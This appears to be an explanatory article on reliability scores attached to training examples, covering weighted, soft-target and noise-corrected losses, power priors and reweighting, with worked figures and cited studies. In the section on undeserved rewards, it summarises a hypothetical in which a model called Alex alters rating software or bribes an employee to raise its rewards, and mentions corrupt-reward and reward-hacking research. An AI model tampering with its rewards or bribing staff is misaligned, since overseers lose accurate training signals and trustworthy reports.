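# Reliability scores on training examples and how they weight learning

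## What a reliability score is and why people propose one

A reliability score is a number c from 0 to 1 attached to one example in a machine-learning system's training data. Unless an author defines it otherwise, it is the estimated probability that the example's recorded label or reward is right. A photograph might score 0.99 if an expert has checked its label, and 0.6 if the label came from an anonymous upload. Some authors call the number a credibility score or a trust score. It usually serves as a loss weight, a factor that sets how much the example counts during training, so that a doubtful example has a small effect instead of a full effect or none.

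Researchers who train language models on human judgements use reliability scores because the judgements are often poor. Engineers who gather readings from many devices use them because some devices are easier to tamper with than others. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, have argued for something similar because, in their view, no feedback deserves complete trust.

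### How ordinary training counts examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. In supervised learning, the developer starts with input-output pairs (x, y), such as an image and the name of the object in it, or a question and its answer. The network turns x into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ measures how far the prediction is from y. For classification, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the recorded label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

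The gradient ∇ℓ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Training moves every parameter a small step down its slope. In practice the computer takes a batch of B examples at a time and averages their gradients:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · [∇ℓ(x₁, y₁) + … + ∇ℓ(x_B, y_B)]

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Every example in the batch has the same factor, 1/B, regardless of who supplied y or how carefully they did it.

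Records with equal factors do not have equal influence on training, and wrong records have more. Suppose a task has two labels and the network already assigns probability 0.9 to the true one. If the record is labelled correctly, the gradient at the network's output (before conversion into a probability) has size 0.1. If the label has been swapped, the gradient has size 0.9. The wrong record therefore pushes the network nine times as hard as the right one would, and away from something it had correctly learned.

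Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of record, the transition (s, a, r, s′). In state s, an agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state or an action. Q-learning, a standard method, moves its estimate Q(s, a) a little way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the basic method, the step size is the same for every transition, so a false reward gets the same weight as a correct one. The error then spreads to earlier states, because their values are calculated from the values of the states that follow.

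Language models learn from both kinds of record. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book describes the early recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and optimising against that model. The talk *Towards Reliable Alignment* describes a reward model as a network that takes a piece of text, such as a question with an answer, and outputs a number meant to capture how a person would judge it. The reward model learns from preferences, which annotators give by picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. Each preference is thus an input-output pair, and a mistaken one can distort the rewards the language model later receives.

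### The extra field

The proposal adds a reliability score, c, to each training example. The pair (x, y) becomes (x, y, c), and the transition (s, a, r, s′) becomes (s, a, r, s′, c).

*Trust Functions* (2026) formalizes the reliability score for weak labels, which are labels produced by a model less capable than the one in training. A trust function takes features of an input and its weak label and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the paper interprets as the estimated probability that the label is correct. The function must work without access to the true answer, because a developer who had that answer would train on it and need no score. The score c is therefore always an estimate, and its quality has to be tested empirically. If the scores are well calibrated, 80% of the examples scored 0.8 have correct labels.

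Nobody can assess more than a small fraction of a large training corpus, so the simplest form of the proposal also needs a default score for examples that no person, model or rule has assessed.

### Errors in human feedback

People most often propose reliability scores because annotators make mistakes. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, lists gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases among the causes. It connects these limitations to reward models' known tendency to give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to its factual correctness.

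*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) estimates how common the errors are in Anthropic-HH, a 2022 dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness that much alignment research of the time used. The researchers took eight reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark and counted, for each pair of responses, how many of them preferred the response the original annotator had chosen. None did for 7.11% of the pairs, and only one to three did for another 18.66%, so 25.8% of the data had low or no agreement. All eight models agreed with the annotator on only 37.07% of the pairs. Agreement was lower on the harmlessness data, where 39% of pairs fell into the two lowest groups, compared with 21% for helpfulness.

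Some of the errors are obvious. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, one reply recommended a dog bed and toys. The annotator preferred another reply, which suggested that the user talk with the dog and let it explain its needs.

The committee's votes can also be wrong, because its reward models learned from preference data too. So Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of four agreement groups and had three new annotators judge them, this time with the options "both are good" and "both are bad". The new judgements broadly followed the committee's votes. Among pairs with an original label that no reward model had agreed with and that most of the new annotators also rejected, 64% were simply mislabelled. The others involved subjective questions, differing standards, or two responses that were both harmful or both misinformed or irrelevant. The sample is small, and many harmlessness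 pairs offered only a choice between bad answers, so the figure of a quarter is better read as the share of doubtful labels than as an error rate.

The doubtful labels did harm training. Yeh and colleagues cleaned the dataset automatically and trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model of the period, on the result. With GPT-4 as judge, it won or tied 77% of comparisons against the same model trained on the original data. This experiment tested cleaning rather than weighting, but the committee's votes could also serve as scores, so that a pair with six votes out of eight would get 0.75. The vote count does not show whether three quarters of such pairs are really right.

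### Rewards that turn out to be undeserved

In reinforcement learning, a wrong reward does more damage than a stray wrong label because the agent's behaviour determines how often the error recurs. In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalised this problem as the Corrupt Reward MDP, a Markov decision process in which the observed reward may differ from the true one because of a sensory error or software bug. If a faulty sensor gives the maximum reward in some state, an agent that maximises observed reward will prefer that state, however low its true reward. The researchers found that traditional methods did poorly even under strong simplifying assumptions and even when the agent tried to compensate for the corruption. They investigated two remedies, one of which was richer data.

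An overseer may also learn only later that a reward was undeserved. Ajeya Cotra, in appendices on the blog Cold Takes, imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on human ratings. Alex might alter the software so that a click on "thumbs down" is recorded in the database as a "thumbs up", or bribe an employee to change its rewards. Cotra treats these cases as speculative, and expects that people who discovered them later would probably punish Alex retroactively. A late penalty would still leave the original reward in the record.

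If each transition had a reliability score c, the overseer could set c close to zero for the affected steps. This is most useful when the overseer knows that a reward is suspect but not what it should have been. If the overseer knows the right reward, it is simpler to correct r. Neither edit reverses updates already made to the network. An edit takes effect when training draws on the stored transition again, or when the developer trains a new model from the corrected record.

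### Sources of unequal quality

People already discount what they hear from poor sources, though imperfectly. In the two experiments in *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (*eLife*, 2025), participants chose repeatedly between two lotteries and heard the outcomes from sources that varied in credibility and sometimes lied. Participants learned more from the more credible sources, as they should under probability theory, but in one experiment they also learned from sources they knew were fully unreliable. An explicit reliability weight would at least allow the discount to be calculated.

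Murphy, Roedig and colleagues at University College Cork and Dell asked, in *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning* (2023), whether a learning algorithm does better when it weights data by a score based on where the data came from. They had in mind networks of sensors and other devices whose readings pass through many parties. Each reading can carry trust metadata: the device's security class, the installer's qualifications, whether the data was encrypted in transit, and whether anyone could have altered it in storage. Existing frameworks combine these facts into a confidence score, which the team used as the weight.

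One of their two tasks was to predict Californian house values from location and income, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees). They marked between 10% and 90% of the training records as suspect and gave each suspect record a 50% chance of having its latitude moved two degrees north. They then compared three ways of training: weighting all records equally, removing the suspect records, and giving suspect records a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 10. With unaltered data, the forest reached an R² of 0.824, meaning it explained about 82% of the variation in house values. As the share of suspect records grew, predictions got worse under both equal weighting and removal, and the 10-to-1 weighting could beat removal.

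The experiment's design explains much of this. Half the suspect records were intact, and the altered ones still held correct incomes and house values, so removing them discarded much sound information. Weighting also left the altered records with considerable influence. When 90% of the records were suspect, about 45% were altered, and weighting reduced their share of the total weight to 24%. When only a small part of the data was suspect, removing it did little or no harm.

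The other task, predicting the occupations of a Portuguese bank's customers with a single decision tree, provides weaker evidence. Weighting generally did better, but accuracy was 41.12% even on clean data, and the methods differed by at most a couple of percentage points. In both tasks the experimenters knew exactly which records were suspect, because they had tampered with them. Murphy and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and list calculating trust scores as a subject for further research. They used only two score values and no neural network, so their results are only suggestive for large models.

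### Proposals on the forums and in papers

The closest argument on the alignment forums is in Abram Demski's 2020 research agenda, *Learning Normativity*. Demski wrote that "Any one piece of feedback is suspect" because teachers get things wrong, dictionaries contain misspellings, and reward signals can be corrupt. Demski's main example is a child learning a language from speakers who make mistakes. The child has to separate errors from correct usage, which Demski compares to throwing out data that is probably wrong.

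A follow-up post from early 2021, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, turns the point into a requirement that a learning system accept uncertain feedback, so that people can express their doubt when they give it. Here the person giving the feedback scores its reliability, so that the system doesn't treat any evidence as absolute.

Demski did not think this was enough, because people also have systematic biases. To handle those, Demski wanted "reinterpretable" feedback, whose meaning the system can revise as it learns more about the people who gave it. A single number does not allow this. If a teacher always overrates long answers, a low c reduces the effect of every rating, but the remaining effect still favors length. Demski's own sketch of a learning system also failed to meet this requirement, since it permanently fixed the effect of each piece of feedback. According to a reply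 written for the Alignment Newsletter, in the discussion of these posts, it often helps just to make feedback uncertain. The reply's example was the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better option, and which may succeed simply because it leaves room for error.

Oleg Trott proposed labeling some internet text "true" or "false" and the rest "unknown", which is closer to a scheme with a default. The labels would be attached to the text, not used to weight the loss.

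Published papers describe the calculation more concretely. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), a weak model answers each question several times under varied wording, and answers that recur more often get higher scores. The score then multiplies the loss when a stronger model trains on that question and answer. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) scores the two answers being compared rather than the preference between them, so a pair with low-scoring answers has less influence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the likely true label, and adjusts training according to how much the annotators agree.

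*DC-W2S* (2026) scores the label on each step of a chain of reasoning rather than on the answer as a whole. One of its two signals is 1 minus the variance of the yes-or-no verdicts of several automatic labellers. With population variance, the signal is 0.75 when the labellers split evenly and 1 when they all agree. It is a sensible measure of agreement but not a probability, so 0.75 does not mean that the label has a 75% chance of being right. Readers often need to check what the reliability scores in this literature measure before comparing them.

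For transitions, the method closest to a reliability score comes from *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026). Reward hacking means earning high reward while failing at the intended task. The algorithm treats each incoming transition as a proposed change to the agent and forecasts how training would go with and without it. The learner evaluates each transition before learning from it, so nobody has to assign a score in advance.

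No published proposal appears to combine a credibility field on every pair or transition, scores from people or models for some of them, and one default score for the rest. No one appears to have tested that combination at scale either. The weak-to-strong methods don't need a default because they can compute a score for every label they use. *Data quality for alignment*, an overview of work on better human feedback, estimates that the field has the equivalent of only 20 to 50 full-time researchers.

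### Difficulty, usefulness and confidence

Reliability differs from difficulty, since a correct answer to a hard question deserves a high reliability score and a typing error in an easy sum deserves a low one. People confuse the two because annotators disagree more on hard or ambiguous items, and disagreement is a convenient basis for a score. *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses datasets where the disagreement is real. In one, ChaosNLI, 100 people judged each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If 60 say "neither" and 40 say "implies", labelling the pair "neither" with a reliability score of 0.6 treats the 40 as mistaken, when the sentences may allow both readings. A soft target keeps that information by giving "neither" a probability of 0.6 and "implies" a probability of 0.4.

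In a hand-checked sample of Anthropic-HH, the new annotators sometimes disagreed among themselves. Yeh and colleagues traced only 2% of these cases to mislabelling and almost all the rest to differing thresholds, differing criteria or the subjectivity of the question.

*Decomposing A Neural Learner* (2026) defines "reliability score" differently, as the probability that the response is predictable from the available features. An accurately recorded coin toss would score low under that definition, because nothing in the input predicts it, but would score 1 under the definition used here.

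Reliability also differs from usefulness. A network learns almost nothing from the thousandth copy of a correct example, even though that copy is perfectly reliable. The altered housing records improved the predictions despite being unreliable. Developers have long weighted data for reasons unrelated to trust, most often to keep a common class from outweighing a rare one. They can multiply such a weight by c, but the product is no longer a probability, so it is better to store the two separately.

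Finally, a reliability score can be confused with the model's own confidence. *Trust but Verify* (2020) uses "credibility" for a property of a classifier's predictions, derives it from the loss of the trained model's output, and contrasts it with credibility assigned from a set of labelled pairs. A reliability score is attached to the training record, while the learner's confidence changes with every update. If a developer used that confidence in place of c, training would discount exactly the labels that contradict the network, including correct ones that could have fixed its errors.

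The two are more closely related when a model produced the label, because that model's confidence is then some evidence about the record. Raw confidence is not very good evidence, though, and *Conformal Feedback Alignment* notes that the confidence models report in themselves is poorly calibrated. The paper instead uses conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that converts a raw score into a better-grounded estimate of reliability. When the model's internals are available, the raw score is the likelihood the model assigns to the answer. When they are not, the score depends on how often an answer recurs across repeated samples and how widely the samples vary.

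## How a score changes the loss on an input-output pair

The simplest way to use a reliability score c is to multiply the loss by it. There are several others, and different uses can push a network in opposite directions even when the record and score are the same. The differences are clearest when a label has only two possible values.

Suppose a network answers yes/no questions. For each question it computes a number z, called the logit, and converts it into p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the probability it assigns to the recorded answer. The ordinary loss is −log p. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the slope of the loss is −(1 − p), and a training step pushes z up with strength 1 − p. A developer can also split the target, with probability t on the recorded answer and 1 − t on the other. The loss is then −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), and the push becomes t − p, which raises p when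 it is below t and lowers p when it is above t.

### Four treatments of a yes/no label

The weighted loss is −c log p, and its push is c(1 − p). This equals [c + (1 − c)p] − p, so the implied target is a blend of the recorded answer (share c) and the network's current prediction (share 1 − c). *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, lists weighting and this kind of blending, "label refurbishment", as separate groups of methods. The two give identical gradients if the blending share is c and the prediction inside the target stays fixed during the step. Weighting by c thus amounts to assuming that a doubtful record has a 1 − c chance of containing no information.

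A soft target uses the score c as the target t. The loss is then −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p) and the push is c − p, so a record with a score of 0.9 moves the network's output p toward 0.9, where the push becomes zero.

The noise-corrected likelihood models how the record came about. Either the recorded answer is true and the annotator got it right, or the other answer is true and the annotator got it wrong. If annotators are right with probability c whatever the truth is, the probability of this record is c·p + (1 − c)(1 − p), and the loss is

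−log[c·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

Its push is (2c − 1)·p(1 − p) / [c·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)], which moves the prediction toward a target of c·p / [c·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)]. By Bayes' rule, this target is the probability that the record is right, given the annotator's accuracy c and the network's current prediction p.

The fourth treatment comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, who showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) how to build a loss whose average over the annotator's errors equals the ordinary loss on the true label. When both labels have the same error rate, this unbiased corrected loss is

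[−c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)] / (2c − 1)

Let A be the ordinary loss on the true label and B the ordinary loss on the false one. A correct record, which has probability c, gives a loss of (cA − (1 − c)B)/(2c − 1), and an incorrect record gives (cB − (1 − c)A)/(2c − 1). The average is A, because the B terms cancel and the A terms have the coefficient (c² − (1 − c)²)/(2c − 1), which equals 1. The push is c/(2c − 1) − p. At c = 0.9 the target is 1.125, which is more than any probability can be, so the loss overshoots on each correct record, and this compensates for the incorrect ones.

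When the network is undecided (p = 0.5), the ordinary push is 0.5, and the four treatments change it as follows. A minus sign means a push towards the answer the annotator did not record.

| Treatment | Push | c = 0.9 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | c(1 − p) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Soft target | c − p | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Noise-corrected likelihood | (2c − 1)·p(1 − p) / [c·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)] | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
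| Unbiased corrected loss | c/(2c − 1) − p | 0.625 | undefined | −0.625 |

A yes/no record with a score of 0.5 carries no information about the right answer, yet the weighted loss still pushes the network towards its label at half strength. If careless annotators tick "yes" every time, the network learns to output "yes". The soft target gives no push at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.9 it would push down by 0.4, so an uninformative record would undo confidence that the network had gained from better ones. The noise-corrected likelihood gives no gradient, because c·p + (1 − c)(1 − p) is 0.5 whatever p is. The unbiased loss is undefined at this score because it divides by zero.

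At c = 0.1 the recorded answer is wrong nine times in ten, so it is good evidence for the opposite answer. Only the weighted loss makes no use of that evidence, and it still trains the model slightly toward the recorded answer. Natarajan and colleagues assume that the two error rates add up to less than 1, which here means c is above 0.5. Their formula also works below 0.5, where it gives the same result as swapping the label and using a score of 0.9.

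For a developer who wants to keep a plain weight on yes/no labels, 2c − 1 is a better weight than c, because the noise-corrected gradient in the table is exactly 2c − 1 times the ordinary one at p = 0.5. This weight is 0.8 for a score of 0.9 and 0 for a score of 0.5.

### When the network already leans one way

At p = 0.5 the soft target and the noise-corrected likelihood look the same. They separate once the network has a firm prediction. With the score held at 0.9:

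| Treatment | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Weighted loss | 0.891 | 0.45 | 0.009 |
| Soft target | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Noise-corrected likelihood | 0.073 | 0.40 | 0.009 |
| Unbiased corrected loss | 1.115 | 0.625 | 0.135 |

When the recorded output contradicts a network that is 99% sure, the noise-corrected likelihood produces almost no gradient, because an annotator error is by far the more likely explanation. The other treatments produce a gradient close to or above full strength. When the recorded output matches a confident network's prediction, the soft target lowers the network's confidence.

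The unbiased loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, and it has no lower limit. At c = 0.9, it is −0.17 when p is 0.9 and −0.86 when p is 0.999. A network flexible enough to memorise individual records can therefore keep reducing the loss by becoming more certain of each one, including those that are wrong. *SIGUA* (2018) identifies these negative values as a cause of overfitting in deep networks.

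Lower scores make the problem worse. At c = 0.51 the target is 25.5, so each record pushes an undecided network by 25, towards the truth 51% of the time and away from it 49% of the time. The average push is 0.51 × 25 − 0.49 × 25 = 0.5, the same as from a clean label, but each individual push is fifty times as large. The guarantee that Natarajan and colleagues prove also weakens as c approaches 0.5, because the bound on the steepness of the corrected loss is proportional to 1/(2c − 1). The method can still work well for simple models. On an artificial dataset, their methods exceeded 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

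*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended both corrected losses to more than two labels. It uses a matrix T whose entries give the probability that an annotator records label j when the true label is i. The "forward" correction multiplies the network's predictions by T and generalises the noise-corrected likelihood. The "backward" correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T and generalises the unbiased loss. The backward version has the stronger guarantee because it matches the clean loss on average for every possible network, while the forward version only shares the clean loss's best solution. In experiments with images and film reviews, however, the forward version did better. Patrini and colleagues also consider it an important practical advantage that the forward version doesn't require explicitly inverting a matrix.

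Soft targets and the unbiased loss turn out to be two ends of one scale. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, study label smoothing, which takes a share r of the target away from the recorded label and spreads it evenly over all labels. They allow r to be negative. With two labels, a soft target of 0.9 corresponds to r = 0.2 and the unbiased loss at c = 0.9 corresponds to r = −0.25. For labels with an error rate e, the best choice in their analysis is

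r = (r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e)

where r* is the rate that would be best on clean data. If clean data need no smoothing and 10% of the labels are wrong, this gives −0.25, exactly the unbiased loss. If clean data do benefit from smoothing, with r* = 0.3 for example, positive smoothing remains best until the error rate passes 15%. The reason is that errors in the records already blur what the network learns from similar inputs, and a soft target blurs it again. Experiments on small datasets showed the same shift from positive to negative rates as noise increased. Wei and colleagues also found that it helped to start with the ordinary loss and switch to a negative rate later, when the network had learned the easy, mostly clean examples.

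All the corrected losses require the error rates as an input. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck in applying them, and a reliability score would provide those rates. The original methods use one error rate per label for the whole dataset, but a score differs from record to record. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the corrected loss to error rates that may vary with the input.

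In one setting, a plain weight other than c is provably right. Natarajan and colleagues consider labels with unequal error rates. Suppose 40% of true "yes" cases are recorded as "no", while true "no" cases are always recorded correctly. Their formula gives each "yes" record a weight of 0.7 and each "no" record a weight of 0.3. With those weights, the best classifier on the noisy data makes the same decisions as the best one on clean data. When the two error rates are equal, both weights are 0.5 and weighting has no effect.

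### Free text and the mixture loss

If a recorded "yes" is wrong, the answer must be "no", but errors in language are much less informative. If a record wrongly gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, ruling out 1932 leaves all the other years. With K possible answers, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the noise-corrected likelihood becomes −log[c·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)/(K − 1)], and its gradient is zero at c = 1/K instead of 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore still counts in favour of the recorded answer on a four-way multiple-choice question, and almost any score does in free text, where K is very large.

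A convenient model for text supposes that an unreliable answer has nothing to do with the question and comes from some fixed distribution q(y). This might be the frequency of each answer in the dataset as a whole, or its probability under a language model that has not seen the question. The loss is then

−log[c·p(y|x) + (1 − c)·q(y)]

Only the first term depends on the network's parameters, so the gradient is −c∇p / [c·p + (1 − c)q]. Since ∇p = p·∇log p, this equals the ordinary gradient ∇(−log p) multiplied by

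w = c·p / [c·p + (1 − c)·q]

This effective weight is never negative, so the mixture loss never pushes the network towards an opposite answer. The weight equals c when p = q, exceeds c when the network assigns the answer a higher probability than q does, and falls below c when the network assigns it a lower one.

With c = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the effective weight is 0.999 if the network gives the recorded answer a probability of p = 0.2, and 0.08 if p = 0.00001. The low weight is sensible if the recorded answer is a typing error, but a correct answer that the network did not expect gets the same weight. If someone has checked the record and raised the score c to 0.999, the weight at p = 0.00001 is 0.91.

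Repetition also helps, because each small step raises p, which raises the weight on the next record with the same answer. The same happens with frequently repeated errors.

The discount gets larger for longer answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time). Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the network assigns each one a probability 10% lower than q does. The ratio p/q is then 0.9 to the power 100, about 0.00003, and the effective weight falls from 0.9 to about 0.0002. If each probability is instead 10% higher than under q, the weight is almost exactly 1, so the mixture loss behaves much like a filter when applied to whole answers.

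Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, derived a similar weight for single tokens without using a reliability score. They wanted a measure of the distance between model and data that is less sensitive to outliers than the usual one. Their method multiplies each token's loss by p/[γ + (1 − γ)p], where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant factor, this is the mixture's effective weight when every token has the same score and the same q. Early in training, when predictions are close to random, this weight would suppress the loss on nearly every token, so Ji and colleagues set a minimum for it.

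The clearest evidence on weights that depend on the model's belief comes from *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned open language models with the loss −p in place of −log p, which multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by p, the model's probability for that token. The new loss was a large improvement on mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 32.8 over five tests, compared with 17.0 under the ordinary loss. On puzzles with large letters drawn in keyboard characters, the ordinary loss brought Qwen2.5-7B to 35.2% exact answers, while the new loss left it at zero. There was little difference on medical questions.

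Before fine-tuning, a Qwen mathematics model already gave tokens in the mathematics data an average probability of 0.81, compared with about 0.01 for tokens in the puzzles. Giving less weight to unexpected tokens helped where the model's predictions were mostly right and prevented learning where the material was new. The −p loss is more extreme than a mixture because no score can override the model's prediction, but a mixture with middling scores has the same weakness.

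*Decomposing A Neural Learner* uses the mixture formula directly and calls the effective weight the posterior reliability. One network learns to predict the response while a second estimates the score from the input. The distribution q is also estimated from the data. Training alternates between computing the posterior weights and updating both networks with those weights held fixed. The paper proves that if the reliability estimates are exact, the best possible predictor recovers the true distribution of the predictable responses.

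The weights depend on the predictor, which itself learns from the weighted data. For classification, estimating q with the posterior weights could make the model collapse, so the method uses the second network's score for that step until training has converged. A score from outside the training loop would at least keep one part of the calculation fixed. Overall accuracy barely changed. On simulated data it was 62%, against 61% for an ordinary network, and on the direction of JPMorgan's share price it was 44% for both. The benefit was showing where predictions deserved more trust. Both networks had a single hidden layer of 64 units, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work for language models.

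### Numerical targets

For a measured quantity such as a temperature or a price, the useful question is usually how far off the record is likely to be. Suppose record i equals the true value f(xᵢ) plus a random error from a normal distribution with variance σᵢ². The negative log-likelihood of the record is

(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ + a constant

If the variances are known, the last two terms don't affect training. The remaining term is the ordinary squared error multiplied by 1/σᵢ² (inverse-variance weighting), apart from a factor of one half that all records share.

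For example, one thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 20, and another with a typical error of 2 degrees reads 23. The weights are 1 and 1/4, and the combined estimate is (20 + 23/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 20.6 degrees. Its variance is 0.8, the lowest that any weighted average of the two readings can have. A plain average gives 21.5 degrees with a variance of 1.25.

A score defined as the chance of being right doesn't fit the inverse-variance formula, because inverse variances aren't probabilities and can exceed 1. For example, a thermometer might be accurate to within about a degree 90% of the time and otherwise return a random number from a 25-degree range. Inverse-variance weighting, which suits instruments that are always slightly off, would give all its readings the same low weight. The mixture formula suits instruments like this one that occasionally fail. It gives a weight of 0.99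 to a reading that matches the prediction and 0.0003 to one 5 degrees away.

### The power prior and Bayesian data reweighting

Statisticians who analyse clinical trials have a related problem. An older trial of the same treatment contains useful information, but patients or care may have changed since. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts from a prior distribution over the unknown quantity θ and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data for each value of θ. Chen and Ibrahim, in *Power prior distributions for regression models* (2000), proposed raising the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

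prior for the new trial ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ · π₀(θ)

Here π₀ is the prior before any data. Taking the logarithm turns the exponent a₀ into a factor, so a power prior multiplies the log-loss of every old record by a₀, just as a weighted loss does. At a₀ = 0 the analyst ignores the old trial, and at a₀ = 1 old and new patients count equally. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, which uses one cancer trial as historical data for another, limits a₀ to at most 1 because it generally makes no sense to give old data more weight than new.

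*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows that for yes/no outcomes, the exponent a₀ just multiplies the old counts. Suppose 30 of 100 patients responded in the old trial, 10 of 20 responded in the new one, and π₀ is uniform, which adds one success and one failure. With a₀ = 0.2, the old trial counts as 6 successes and 14 failures. The estimated response rate is then (6 + 10 + 1)/(20 + 20 + 2) = 40%, compared with 34% at full weight and 50% without the old data. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* also interprets the exponent as adding a₀ × n₀ patients to the new study, and reports that the main criticism of the method is the difficulty of choosing a₀.

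The best exponent can be very different from a probability of correctness. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) shows that for large old datasets the best exponent is about d/(2·N₀·D₀), where d is the number of parameters, N₀ the number of old records, and D₀ the average divergence per record between the old and new conditions. With 10 parameters, 10,000 old records and a divergence of 0.01, the exponent is 0.05. With 100,000 old records it is 0.005. In both cases the old data count as 500 records. Each old record may be accurate, but they all share the same bias, and collecting more of them doesn't remove it. Scores that don't account for this bias will give far too much influence to a large, accurate and slightly outdated dataset.

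The power prior normally discounts whole datasets rather than single records. *From priors to performance* (2026) compares it with an alternative that blends a prior learned from the old trial's data with a vague prior. This blend resembles the mixture loss. The analyst chooses the initial blending weight, which is then updated using the new trial's data. If the two trials conflict, the old one automatically loses influence, which cannot happen when the power prior's exponent is fixed.

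Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2016), in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*, give every record its own exponent and infer all the exponents from the data. The quantity to maximise is, roughly, the sum of each weight times its record's log-likelihood, plus a term for a prior on the weights. That prior is necessary because the calculation could otherwise improve its result by shrinking the weight of every unlikely record to zero. With one choice of prior the best weight is

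w = (a − 1)/(b + loss)

where a and b are constants. For a = 2 and b = 1, a record with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.91, and one with a loss of 9 gets 0.1. This is a much gentler discount than the mixture's, which shrinks exponentially as the loss grows. For their experiments Wang and colleagues preferred other priors, including one that keeps every weight below 1.

In one simulation, waiting times on a computer network averaged 5 units in normal operation and 50 during failures, which accounted for a quarter of the measurements. An ordinary model estimated the normal average at 18, while the reweighted model estimated it at 5 and gave the failure measurements weights of almost zero.

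In other experiments, such weights measured how typical a record was. Wang and colleagues simulated a study of color blindness in which family history mattered much more for men than for women, and the model was not given anyone's sex. The reweighted model recovered the correct figure for men, who were the majority, by giving less weight to women's records, even though those records were accurate. On a dataset of a million film ratings, the users with reduced weights were enthusiasts who watched films of every kind. Prediction improved in both cases, but a developer who read the weights as reliability scores would wrongly conclude that the women and the film enthusiasts had supplied bad data.

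### Filtering and sampling

Filtering is weighting with only two weights, 0 and 1. It saves computation, since a record with a weight of 0.01 takes as much computation to process as one with a weight of 1. It also discards the partial information in records just below the threshold, though this can do little harm. Li and colleagues tried a version of the ordinary loss that skips every token that the model gives a probability under 0.2. On mathematics, this version scored 32.0 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.8 for the smooth weight. With a larger model, it scored 38.2, compared with 36.5 for the smooth weight.

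A developer can also leave the loss unchanged and draw reliable examples more often. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the underlying identity: the average of a quantity under one distribution equals its weighted average under another, with the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight. Take four examples with scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Weighting gives an average gradient of (g₁ + g₂ + 0.5g₃ + 0.5g₄)/4. Sampling in proportion to the scores draws the examples with probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, for an average gradient of (g₁ + g₂ + 0.5g₃ + 0.5g₄)/3. Both averages have the same direction, and sampling with a learning rate three quarters as large makes the average steps equal. Under sampling, a doubtful example is drawn less often but has its full effect each time.

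The equivalence depends on how the software averages a batch. Some programs divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples. The weight then cancels in a batch of one, and in a small batch it matters only relative to the other examples' weights. Even when the software divides by the number of examples, equal average steps don't determine where training ends up, and in large networks the influence of weights can fade as training continues.

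### What the score has to mean

These treatments need different numbers, even when the numbers are all called reliability. Suppose 1% of card payments are fraudulent, and a reviewer correctly labels 90% of fraudulent payments and 90% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 payments, the reviewer correctly flags 90 frauds and wrongly flags 990 honest payments, so a "fraud" label is correct in only 90 of 1,080 cases, or 8.3%.

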